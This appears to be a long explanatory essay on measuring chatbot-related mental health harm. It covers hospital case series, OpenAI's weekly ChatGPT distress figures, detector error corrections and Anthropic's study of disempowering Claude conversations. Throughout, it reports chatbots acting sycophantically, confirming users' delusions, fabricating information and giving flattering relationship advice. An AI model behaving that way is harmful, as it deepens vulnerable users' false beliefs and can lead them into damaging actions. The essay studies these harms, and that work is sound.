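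There is some evidence that people in care are more likely to use chatbots. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 27.7% of young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice about it, compared with about 17% of the rest, a figure calculated from the published totals. Distress could easily explain both the chatbot use and the conversations with physicians, but the bias can arise even if using a chatbot doesn't lead anyone to see a doctor.

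### Did GPT-4o cause the increase?

At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues connect this with the model's documented sycophancy, though they say their design can't establish causation. About 57% of the study period came after the release, so if the rate had been constant, 16 of the 28 cases would have come then. Cases were recorded 4.5 times as often after the release as before it.

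But chatbot use also grew greatly. ChatGPT came out a day before the study period began, and *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that it has since reached 800 million weekly users. Suppose use among Vanderbilt's patients rose linearly from zero and the risk per user stayed constant. The total number of cases would then grow with the square of the time elapsed. The first 43% of the period would contain 0.43², or about 18%, of the cases, leaving about 23 of the 28 after May 2024. If use grew with the square of time instead, about 26 would come after May 2024.

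Growth alone could therefore account for the 24 later cases, even without clinicians becoming more alert. GPT-4o may still have contributed, but 28 cases are too few to tell. The 95% interval for the 4.5-fold increase runs from about 1.6 to 18, which is consistent with a large effect of the model or none. And at least nine of the later cases involved either another company's product or one that the notes didn't name.

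### The iceberg and the missing wave

Østergaard calls the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg" and believes far more went undetected. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston who specialises in psychosis and helped devise the four roles that Vanderbilt used, expected a wave of patients after reading the news. In Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, Torous says the wave never came and that AI is very rarely a catalyst of psychosis.

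Østergaard and Torous disagree less than it seems because they are describing different harms. Østergaard means any worsening of a mental illness, including the many cases that never reach the clinical notes. Torous means new psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, and thinks AI more often amplifies existing delusions or becomes their object. The Vanderbilt results fit this view, as AI was a catalyst in three of the 28 cases.

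The lack of a visible wave of cases is also weak evidence about the total. Vanderbilt's 28 cases amount to one every six weeks across a whole medical centre. A psychiatrist with 500 patients like Vanderbilt's would expect to see 0.065 cases in the 40 months. If the true rate were ten times higher, that psychiatrist would have about a 52% chance of seeing none. Torous sees more psychosis than most psychiatrists, so not seeing a wave is somewhat stronger evidence in that case. But Torous also says that people aren't coming to hospital and blaming AI, and patients who believe what a chatbot told them are unlikely to blame it.

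Other clinicians do report cases. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026), more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described mostly negative experiences to The New York Times. A forensic psychiatrist in California said chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of about 30 people evaluated over violent felony charges. These clinicians are also a selected sample, because they chose to respond to a newspaper.

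Psychiatric News reports that the Vanderbilt team searched its records after clinicians there noticed more patients with delusions about AI. Hospitals where clinicians noticed no such increase have less reason to search, so Vanderbilt's recorded rate may be higher than a typical American hospital's, even though the search missed many of Vanderbilt's own cases.

### What routine questions would settle

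Some clinicians have started asking patients about their chatbot use, including the psychiatrist interviewed in University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis*, who hadn't treated anyone whose psychosis a chatbot had triggered. Hudon and colleagues suggest asking how and why patients use AI, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their beliefs or safety, and how it affects their daily lives. They want clinicians to adapt these questions to each patient and ask more when something concerns them. That is sensible in treatment, but it would bias an estimate of how often harm occurs, because clinicians would question patients they already worried about most thoroughly.

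To estimate a rate, clinicians would have to ask every patient the same questions and record every answer, including no. They would then know how many patients use chatbots without trouble, which cannot be determined from the Danish or Vanderbilt notes. They would also have to follow up each apparent case carefully, because false alarms easily outnumber true cases when a harm is rare.

With careful follow-up, 10,000 patients would be enough to test Østergaard's idea that the recorded cases are the tip of an iceberg. Interviewers should find about two cases of worsened delusions among 10,000 similar patients over a similar period if the Danish notes recorded every case, and about 20 if the notes recorded only one in ten. Chance variation would rarely obscure this difference. If the average were two, only about one survey in 4,000 would find nine or more cases.

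## OpenAI's weekly estimates for ChatGPT

OpenAI can search the conversations of people who never see a psychiatrist or write to a support group. In October 2025 it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of distress in a given week. The table includes head counts from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, based on an assumed 800 million weekly users.

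| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The suicide figure for users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Because of rounding, a figure of 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. At the 18 billion messages a week cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs of mental health challenges*, that is between 0.9 million and 2.7 million messages.

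OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the conversations are very rare and that "even small differences in how we measure them can have a significant impact". It also urged caution because its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour are still changing. OpenAI didn't publish the detector's error rates, the number of conversations it examined, how it chose them, or any confidence intervals. It didn't say whether 0.07% is the raw share of users that the detector flagged or a share corrected for the detector's mistakes.

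Two later OpenAI updates contain no new rates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a figure of more than 900 million weekly users, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports only test results. According to the Pulitzer Center, OpenAI has also said that its estimates "come with uncertainty" and may change significantly.

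### What access to all users fixes

Users can be counted without volunteering or realising that a chatbot has harmed them. If OpenAI scans the conversations of all active users, or of a random sample of them, harmed and unharmed users are equally likely to enter the data, so the selection ratio is 1.

A little selection bias remains, because the count covers only people who used ChatGPT that week. It leaves out anyone who has died, is in hospital without a phone, or has given up chatbots after a bad experience. Users who hide their symptoms are in the data, but the detector can't identify them from their conversations.

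The detector then makes a selection of its own, and the flagged users are a selected sample with

selection ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

OpenAI hasn't published the sensitivity or specificity, but if they were 80% and 99.95%, a true case would be 1,600 times as likely as a non-case to be flagged. Even so, if only 0.025% of users were true cases, 71% of the flagged users would be false alarms.

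### Correcting the 0.07%

The correction for a detector's mistakes that Stoye quotes comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by splitting the flagged users into true cases and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

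true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The next table applies this to a flagged rate of 0.07%. All the error rates in it are assumptions.

| Specificity | False alarms per 100,000 unaffected users | True rate if sensitivity is 80% | True rate if sensitivity is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 0.088% | 0.35% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 0.075% | 0.30% |
| 99.95% | 50 | 0.025% | 0.10% |
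| 99.93% | 70 | 0% | 0% |
| 99.90% | 100 | negative | negative |

With 80% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity, about 160,000 of the 560,000 flagged users would be true cases and 400,000 would be false alarms. The detector would miss another 40,000 cases. If the specificity were 0.02 percentage points lower, every flagged user could be a false alarm.

The last row is impossible, because a detector with 99.90% specificity would flag about 0.1% of users even if none of them were ill. If 0.07% is the raw flagged share and the detector does better than chance, its specificity must be at least 99.93%. Even with a specificity that high, the true rate could be zero. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that negative estimates are common in practice. They also object that the correction treats the error rates as known, when researchers have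 to estimate them from data.

In an East African survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, a rapid HIV test came back positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. The estimate of the test's specificity came from a separate study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors cut the rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that one person had tested negative, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%.

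OpenAI would need a far larger check. Suppose psychiatrists identified 10,000 users without signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector wrongly flagged five of them. The 95% interval for five events is 1.62 to 11.67, so the detector's specificity could be between about 99.88% and 99.98%. With 80% sensitivity, the true rate could be between zero and about 0.07%. A check of a million such users with 500 false alarms would narrow the range for the true rate to between 0.02% and 0.03%.

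Pinterest, the image-sharing site, also gets false alarms when it measures how often people see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wrongly flagged content is rarely harmless and usually falls just short of a violation. Similarly, a ChatGPT user whom the detector wrongly flags for psychosis may still be frightened or confused.

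### The cases a detector misses

OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. This suggests that the raw count of flagged users is more likely to be too high than too low, but confirming this would require knowing how many cases the detector misses.

To estimate that number, reviewers have to sample unflagged conversations too, and they need a lot of them. Suppose they read a random sample of the flagged conversations and confirm 29%, which puts the confirmed cases at 0.02% of all users. If one in 5,000 of the unflagged users is also a case, that adds another 0.02% and doubles the total. Even if reviewers checked 3,000 unflagged users and found no cases, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of 0.1% for that group, five times the share they had confirmed.

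Missed cases can matter a great deal when the detector is a language model. *Catching One in Five* (2026) covers a model that looked for mistakes by automated agents handling customers' transactions. If such a model flags one conversation in ten, the true share with a mistake is between 29% and 56%. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no correction could recover the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction is also unstable for weak detectors because its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, gets close to zero. Small errors in the other numbers then produce huge changes in the result.

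There is some public evidence that OpenAI's safety systems miss things, but it concerns alerts to parents, not the weekly estimates. In October, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported on alerts that didn't arrive. An alert can fail because the detector missed the danger or because the message never went out, so these failures reveal little about sensitivity. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* lists the share of missed alerts among the things outsiders don't know.

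### How many users would be ill anyway

Some ChatGPT users would develop psychosis even if chatbots didn't exist. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 person-years, with a 95% interval of 22.0 to 31.7. At that rate, 900 million people would have about 240,000 new cases a year.

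This background figure is rough. Its interval alone runs from 198,000 to 285,000 cases. *Treated incidence of psychotic disorders*, a study across six countries, found 21.4 cases per 100,000 person-years, which would mean about 193,000 cases. Four-fifths of the studies that Jongsma and colleagues reviewed took place in Europe, whereas ChatGPT has users worldwide. Rates also depend on how researchers look for cases, and national registers showed about 2.5 times as much new schizophrenia as studies that counted people arriving at a clinic.

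Subtracting the background cases from OpenAI's figure does not show how many cases chatbots caused. For 900 million users, 0.07% is 630,000, and subtracting 240,000 leaves 390,000, but the two figures count different things. The 240,000 people become ill during a year, while the 630,000 show signs during a single week, and many of them may have been ill for a decade. The same people may also show signs every week, so multiplying 630,000 by 52 would not give a yearly total. OpenAI's category includes mania without psychosis, which the background rate of 26.6 per 100,000 excludes. And a person can receive a diagnosis without ever mentioning a symptom to ChatGPT.

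A fair comparison would need the share of these same users who would have had symptoms that week without ChatGPT. OpenAI can't get this share from its logs, because everyone in them uses ChatGPT. The weekly figure is compatible with ChatGPT having no effect. For example, if 0.4% of users had a psychotic disorder (a hypothetical figure) and about one in six of them revealed it in their messages in a given week, the weekly figure would be about 0.07%.

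A serious effect could also leave the published weekly figure unchanged. Suppose ChatGPT raised the rate of new psychotic disorders by 10%, causing 24,000 extra cases a year. If all of these people were still ill at the end of the year, and one in six showed signs in a given week, the weekly count would rise by about 4,000 users. The weekly share would rise from 0.0700% to about 0.0704%, which OpenAI would still publish as 0.07%.

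Suicidal thoughts have a much higher background rate than psychosis. Platformer cites a finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Even if each of them had such thoughts in only one week of the year, about 0.24% would have them in an average week. That is more than OpenAI's 0.15%, though OpenAI counted only explicit signs of planning or intent, among users of all ages. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT has no background rate, since nobody could have it without ChatGPT. But attachment isn't a harm in itself, and some users who neglect their friends for a chatbot would have been isolated anyway.

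### Fewer bad replies

OpenAI also said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of undesired replies by 65% to 80% compared with the version from 15 August 2025. An undesired reply is one that did "not fully comply" with the company's own guidelines, so the rate doesn't measure how many users were harmed.

Harm could fall by less or more than bad replies do. Suppose each reply in a risky conversation has a 10% chance of being bad, independent of the others, and the update cuts this to 3.5%, a fall of 65%. In a conversation with 50 replies, the chance of at least one bad reply drops from 99.5% to 83%. If a single bad reply is enough to do harm, the update prevents only about a sixth of the harm. If harm requires three particular replies in a row to be bad, the chance of harm falls by 96%.

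OpenAI published the size of the reduction but not the rates before and after it. A fall from 20% to 7% and one from 0.2% to 0.07% are both 65% reductions, but the first prevents a hundred times as many bad replies. Most of the improvement might also be in minor failures, if the guidelines class both minor omissions and dangerous endorsements as undesired.

OpenAI did publish the before and after scores for hard test conversations. Those scores are the share of replies that passed, and the table shows the share that failed instead.

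| Type of conversation | Fall in bad replies in real use | Failures on hard tests, old GPT-5 | Failures on hard tests, new GPT-5 | Fall on hard tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% | 8% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50% | 3% | 94% |

OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to produce bad replies, and it says that the error rates aren't representative of ordinary use, so an 8% failure rate on these tests doesn't mean that 8% of users with signs of psychosis get a bad reply. Even the relative improvement differs between the tests and real conversations. If OpenAI drew some of the test cases from the old model's failures, regression to the mean would also make the new model look better than it is, as with the transcripts that researchers replayed to GPT-4o.

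Clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If each rated half the replies as undesired, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports a finding from outside OpenAI that the new model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises. Both results support OpenAI's claim that the replies improved, but neither measures harm.

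The percentages in the May 2026 update are harder to interpret. OpenAI wrote that safe replies in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", without giving the starting rate. That could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

### What the critics wanted

Two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had mitigated the mental health problems linked to ChatGPT. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, asked it to prove this. In a New York Times essay, syndicated as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Adler welcomed the new figures as a small step but objected that OpenAI gave no earlier rates for comparison. He wanted regular reports, perhaps every quarter, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems.

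Adler had also warned, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good. This is another kind of selection bias, and access to every conversation doesn't remove it. If a company measures ten harms and publishes the three that look best, each published rate can be accurate while the overall picture is wrong. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but Georgetown Law (2025) notes that the company never explained why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. Georgetown Law also criticises OpenAI for giving too little detail about its methods and not committing to regular updates.

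Other critics, mental health professionals who spoke to The New York Times, said that OpenAI may be understating the risk and that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Five per cent of 800 million is 40 million, about 70 times OpenAI's count for psychosis and mania. The two numbers don't conflict, because people can be prone to delusions without having one, and most of them may never come to harm.

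Regular reports would help only if OpenAI also published the detector's error rates each time. Suppose the true rate stays at 0.025% and the sensitivity at 80%, while engineers improve the specificity from 99.95% to 99.97%. The flagged share drops from 0.07% to 0.05%, a fall of almost 30% with no change in users. OpenAI warned that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

Pinterest does much of this routinely. It estimates its rates every day with confidence intervals and has people check a random subsample of the labels, although it keeps the absolute rates confidential. Its rates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is one more reason not to judge trends in chatbot harm by the number of complaints.

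An early baseline for ChatGPT may be difficult to get. OpenAI wasn't yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress when disturbing conversations began to spread, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. If OpenAI still has conversations from early 2025, it could run its current detector on a random sample of them, check the detector's errors separately for old and new conversations, and publish both rates.

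## Anthropic's 1.5 million Claude conversations

Three months after OpenAI released its estimates, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a similar study with far more detail about its methods. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) describe how they sampled conversations, print the instructions they gave the models that graded them, and report how well the grades matched a person's. They estimate that 0.076% of conversations carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. The sample of 1.5 million conversations is large enough that chance hardly affects that figure, but grading errors could easily halve it or raise it by half.

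### What "disempowerment potential" means

Sharma and colleagues say a conversation has disempowerment potential if it could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They call these reality distortion, value judgment distortion and action distortion. They measure potential because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient knows about an illness. That control creates a risk of undue influence even if the doctor never abuses it.

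Reality distortion potential is severe if the chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information. In one example from the grading instructions, a user claims to predict Bitcoin's price from the phases of the moon and wants to invest their life savings, and the chatbot encourages the idea. The instructions exclude role-play and ordinary coding mistakes, but they include overconfident claims about what other people think or will do. The category is much wider than delusions, since the most common subject of moderate and severe distortions was other people's mental states.

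The 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness in a given week, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead someone.

### How two models graded the conversations

The researchers drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first discarded conversations that were plainly technical or factual and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the three kinds of distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also graded four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability and dependence on the chatbot. To protect privacy, no person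 read the conversations.

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) summarises the study for general readers. The table uses the approximate rates that Anthropic gives there.

| What the model graded | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
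| User's vulnerability | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| User's dependence on the chatbot | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

Severe vulnerability means something like an acute crisis or an immediate danger to the user's safety. It describes the user's situation, which Claude may not have contributed to.

### Small chance error, larger errors elsewhere

A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. The standard error of a Poisson count is roughly its square root, here about 34. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 1,074 to 1,206 conversations, or 0.072% to 0.080%.

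This interval assumes that the conversations are independent, although some come from the same users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. If the 1,140 severe conversations had come from 380 people with three each, the interval would widen to 0.068% to 0.084%, which is still narrow.

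In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model discarded 11.7% of those that Opus graded moderate or severe for any kind of distortion. But users had chosen to rate these 5,000 conversations, and the screen let through 21.6% of them, compared with 7.35% of the random sample, so it may miss a different share of cases in ordinary traffic. The test also treated Opus's grades as correct, so it couldn't reveal cases that both models missed. The screen discarded about 1.39 million conversations from the random sample, and if one in 5,000 of those was severe, the count of severe cases would rise by about a quarter.

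Grading is a bigger problem. One person labelled 50 rated conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched 260 of them exactly (74%), was one level off on 77 and was two or more levels off on 13. Sharma and colleagues emphasise that over 95% were within one level, but that would include a moderate conversation rated as severe, and the published rate depends on the boundary between those two levels. For reality distortion, about 6,100 conversations fell just below that boundary, more than five times as many as fell above it.

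False alarms could matter even more. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* suspected that false alarms alone could exceed 1 in 1,000 conversations. The screen prevents some of them, because Opus can't wrongly flag a conversation that the screen has removed. But if Opus wrongly graded 1% of the 110,233 remaining conversations as severe, there would be about 1,100 false cases, nearly the whole count.

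The next table shows how each error alone would change the 0.076%. The sizes of the errors are assumptions, except for chance and the screen's measured loss.

| Error | Corrected rate |
| --- | --- |
| Chance alone | 0.072% to 0.080% |
| The screen discarded 11.7% of severe cases | 0.086% |
| One in ten "moderate" conversations was really severe | 0.117% |
| Half of the "severe" conversations were really moderate | 0.038% |
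| Opus wrongly graded 0.5% of screened conversations as severe | 0.039% |
| Opus wrongly graded 1% of screened conversations as severe | 0.003% |

The human check doesn't show which row is closest to the truth. The researchers deliberately included many conversations that an early version of the grader had rated severe. This helps test whether Opus detects severe cases, but 50 conversations chosen this way are weak evidence of how often it raises false alarms in ordinary traffic. There was also only one human rater, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. The obvious remedy is to have people read a random sample of the 1,140 conversations rated severe, but Anthropic's privacy rules prevented this.

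In another study, the choice of detector changed the measured rate of a risk factor at least sevenfold. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) applied several detectors to WildChat, a large collection of conversations from people who received access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Simple classifiers flagged about 1.5% to 2.1% of conversations for chatbots claiming emotions or consciousness. A stricter method, which required a language model to confirm the flags, never exceeded 0.2% for any one risk factor.

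### Signs that harm had happened

When Opus found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for evidence that the distortion had occurred. It found such evidence for reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), or about 720. That is roughly one in ten of the approximately 7,200 conversations graded moderate or severe. Dividing 0.048% by the 0.076% graded severe would not give the share of severe conversations that did harm, because the 720 can include conversations graded moderate.

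Users counted only if they said something like "I'm convinced now" about a false belief, or reported having acted on it. Some ended relationships, moved home or confronted people they believed were conspirators. This is closer to a harmful outcome than anything in OpenAI's figures, but it doesn't establish that Claude was the cause. Claude need only have strengthened a delusion the user already had, and there is no background rate for how many of these users would have done the same without a chatbot. Opus also can't always determine from the transcript whether a belief is false. For example, if a user becomes convinced that their partner is lying, the transcript may not show whether that is true.

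Action distortion appeared in only 0.018% of conversations, partly because the test for it was stricter and required the user to report both acting on Claude's guidance and regretting it. Someone who sends a message that Claude drafted, regrets it a week later and never tells Claude isn't counted. Opus found no cases of actual value judgment distortion, which may be the kind that people are least likely to notice and report in the same conversation.

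Sharma and colleagues therefore think their rates of actual harm are probably lower bounds. That makes sense if missed cases outnumber false alarms, but they checked this detector on only a handful of real examples. They argue that if the detector were prone to false alarms, they would have seen many while searching for those examples. They would probably have noticed a very bad detector this way, but they might have missed a false-alarm rate of 3%. At that rate, about 216 of the 720 cases among the 7,200 conversations would be false alarms.

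To learn about harm that never appears in a transcript, researchers need other sources, such as the users themselves. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) examined how the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users related to their use of AI. How people approached AI was generally more closely related to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. A study of this size can detect common differences but not rare harms. Even if 2,000 randomly chosen users included no cases of a harm, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to about 0.15%.

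### The conversations that users rated

Claude users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which also shares the conversation with Anthropic. The company keeps these conversations longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues used 563,612 of them to look for trends from October 2024 to November 2025.

Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and they may be more likely to do so when something has gone very well or very badly. We can roughly estimate the effect by comparing rated conversations with the random sample. Based on the selection formula, the last column shows how many times more likely a conversation with the feature would have to be to get a rating than one without it, to explain the difference.

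| Feature | Random sample, December 2025 | Rated conversations | Implied selection ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild reality distortion potential | 1.7% | About 5% (November 2025) | 3 |
| Moderate vulnerability | 1.8% | About 4% (November 2025) | 2 |
| Evidence of actual reality distortion | 0.048% | About 1% (August 2025) | 21 |

Sharma and colleagues advise against comparing the absolute rates directly. The conversations come from different months and involve different models, so the ratios are only illustrative. If they are roughly right, though, no single correction factor would make the rated conversations representative. Dividing every rate by three would roughly correct the first two rows but leave the last about seven times too high.

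Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common among rated conversations, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued gradually over several months, and Sharma and colleagues think the new models can't fully explain it.

The change may instead reflect who gave feedback and why. As Claude got better at routine work, users may have had fewer basic failures to complain about. If users rated 10,000 conversations in one month, 200 of them worrying, and later stopped rating half of the others, the worrying share would rise from 2% to 3.9%, although there would still be 200. The researchers sampled nearly the same number of rated conversations from almost every month, so their sample can't show whether users rated more worrying conversations or fewer others.

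The published ratings allow a partial test of this explanation. There were about 32 thumbs down for every 100 thumbs up in October 2024, and about 20 by November 2025. If the 12 fewer thumbs down were all complaints about basic failures and nothing else changed, the share of worrying conversations would rise by only about 10%. A larger increase needs a further explanation, such as users no longer praising Claude for code that works.

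Rated conversations shifted from software toward personal topics, but this doesn't fully explain the trend either, because disempowerment potential also rose within the six riskiest topics. Users may have grown more willing to tell Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving feedback. Random samples from each month would remove the uncertainty about who gave feedback, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time.

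### Harm that gets a thumbs up

Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of all rated conversations, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It fell well below average only when there was evidence of actual value judgment or action distortion, which by definition usually involves regret.

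Thumbs-down ratings are a poor way to find users whose beliefs a chatbot has distorted. If 100 of 10,000 rated conversations are worrying, and 85% of those get a thumbs up compared with 80% of the rest, then 15 worrying conversations and 1,980 others get a thumbs down. Worrying conversations would make up 0.75% of those rated thumbs down but 1% of all rated conversations, so a reviewer would find more of them by reading the same number of rated conversations at random.

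Complaints are more useful for detecting harms that people recognise, such as a drafted message that ruined a friendship. The support group also heard from relatives about harms that users didn't recognise, but relatives can't give a conversation a thumbs-down.

### 76,000 conversations a day

Sharma and colleagues apply their rates to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. About 76,000 of these would have severe reality distortion potential, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. Both numbers come from the assumed 100 million conversations, although the news site The Decoder presented them as following from ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

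The assumption of 100 million conversations a day is probably low for ChatGPT. At 18 billion messages a week, conversations would have to average about 26 messages for the total to be that low. The rate is more doubtful. The estimate of 76,000 could be anywhere from 38,000 to 117,000 if we allow only for the errors in the earlier table that come from disagreement about the boundary between moderate and severe. These figures count conversations rather than people, and one person can have several in a day.

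All of this still assumes that Claude's rate holds on another service. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explicitly makes a similar assumption when it applies OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% to American users of all the main chatbots. It notes that the assumption matters more as OpenAI's share of users falls, from around 80% to around 60% during 2024 and 2025. If the rate on other services were 0.30%, the combined rate would be 0.18% when OpenAI's share is 80% and 0.21% when it is 60%.

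### Adjusting for what people talk about

Rates differ between services partly because people use them for different things. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software. A service where people mostly discuss their relationships should have a higher overall rate than one where they mostly write code, even if the chatbot is the same.

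Epidemiologists deal with this through direct standardisation, which they often use to compare death rates in places with older and younger populations. They take the rate in each group and weight it by that group's share of the target population:

standardised rate = w1 × r1 + w2 × r2 + … + wk × rk

Here r is the rate in a group, w is the group's share of the target population, and the shares add up to 100%. The example below uses the paper's rates for personal topics and assumes a rate of 0.5% for all other topics. Both mixes of topics are invented.

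| Topic | Rate | Share on a work-focused service | Share on a personal-advice service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relationships and lifestyle | 8% | 3% | 15% |
| Health, society and culture | 5% | 7% | 20% |
| Everything else | 0.5% | 90% | 65% |
| Standardised rate | | 1.04% | 2.53% |

For the work-focused service, the sum is 0.24% + 0.35% + 0.45%, or 1.04%. The personal-advice service's rate is about 2.4 times as high, only because its mix of topics differs. If severe reality distortion potential varied between topics in the same proportions, the 76,000 conversations a day would become about 185,000. That figure is a guess, because the paper doesn't give separate rates by topic for that category.

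Anthropic's published topic shares can't serve as the weights because a conversation can belong to several topics. Software has about 40% of conversations, education and career 38%, business and finance 26%, science and technology 17% and creative arts 14%, and these five alone add up to 135%. Anthropic would need to assign each conversation a single main topic. It did this in its later study of personal guidance, but only for conversations in which people asked for advice.

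Standardisation also works only if the rate within each topic is the same on both services, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. Different chatbots respond differently to the same messages. When Moore and colleagues replayed the transcripts of delusional users to various models, the share of replies that discouraged violence ranged from 3.6% for a small Qwen model to 51.0% for GPT-5.4. Different services also attract different people. Someone who discusses relationships on a paid companion app may be lonelier than someone who asks Claude about a partner between work tasks.

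Rates can also differ between models from the same company. In the later study, Anthropic found sycophantic replies in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationship guidance, and then trained new models to be less sycophantic. In stress tests on real conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor when giving such guidance. If the personal-advice service in the example used a chatbot with half of Claude's December rate in every topic, its overall rate would be 1.26% instead of 2.53%, and most of its difference from the work-focused service would disappear.

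Sharma and colleagues have published their grading instructions, so other companies could measure the rates on their own services instead of assuming they match Claude's. They would still need people to check the grades on a random sample of their own conversations, because a grader's error rates may also differ between services.

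## Intensive users and the step from conversations to people

Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations. Converting it to a share of people requires knowing how much usage varies from person to person, and whether many users have one harmful conversation each or a few have dozens.

### Emotional use among heavy users

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a joint study of emotional use of ChatGPT, which combined an analysis of real conversations with a survey and a randomised trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the conversation analysis, which used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

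The study's "power users" were people who, on at least one day, ranked among the top 1,000 by number of messages in Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation. They stayed in the group for the rest of the study, so some of them may usually have talked much less than on the day they qualified. The comparison group was a random sample of the feature's users.

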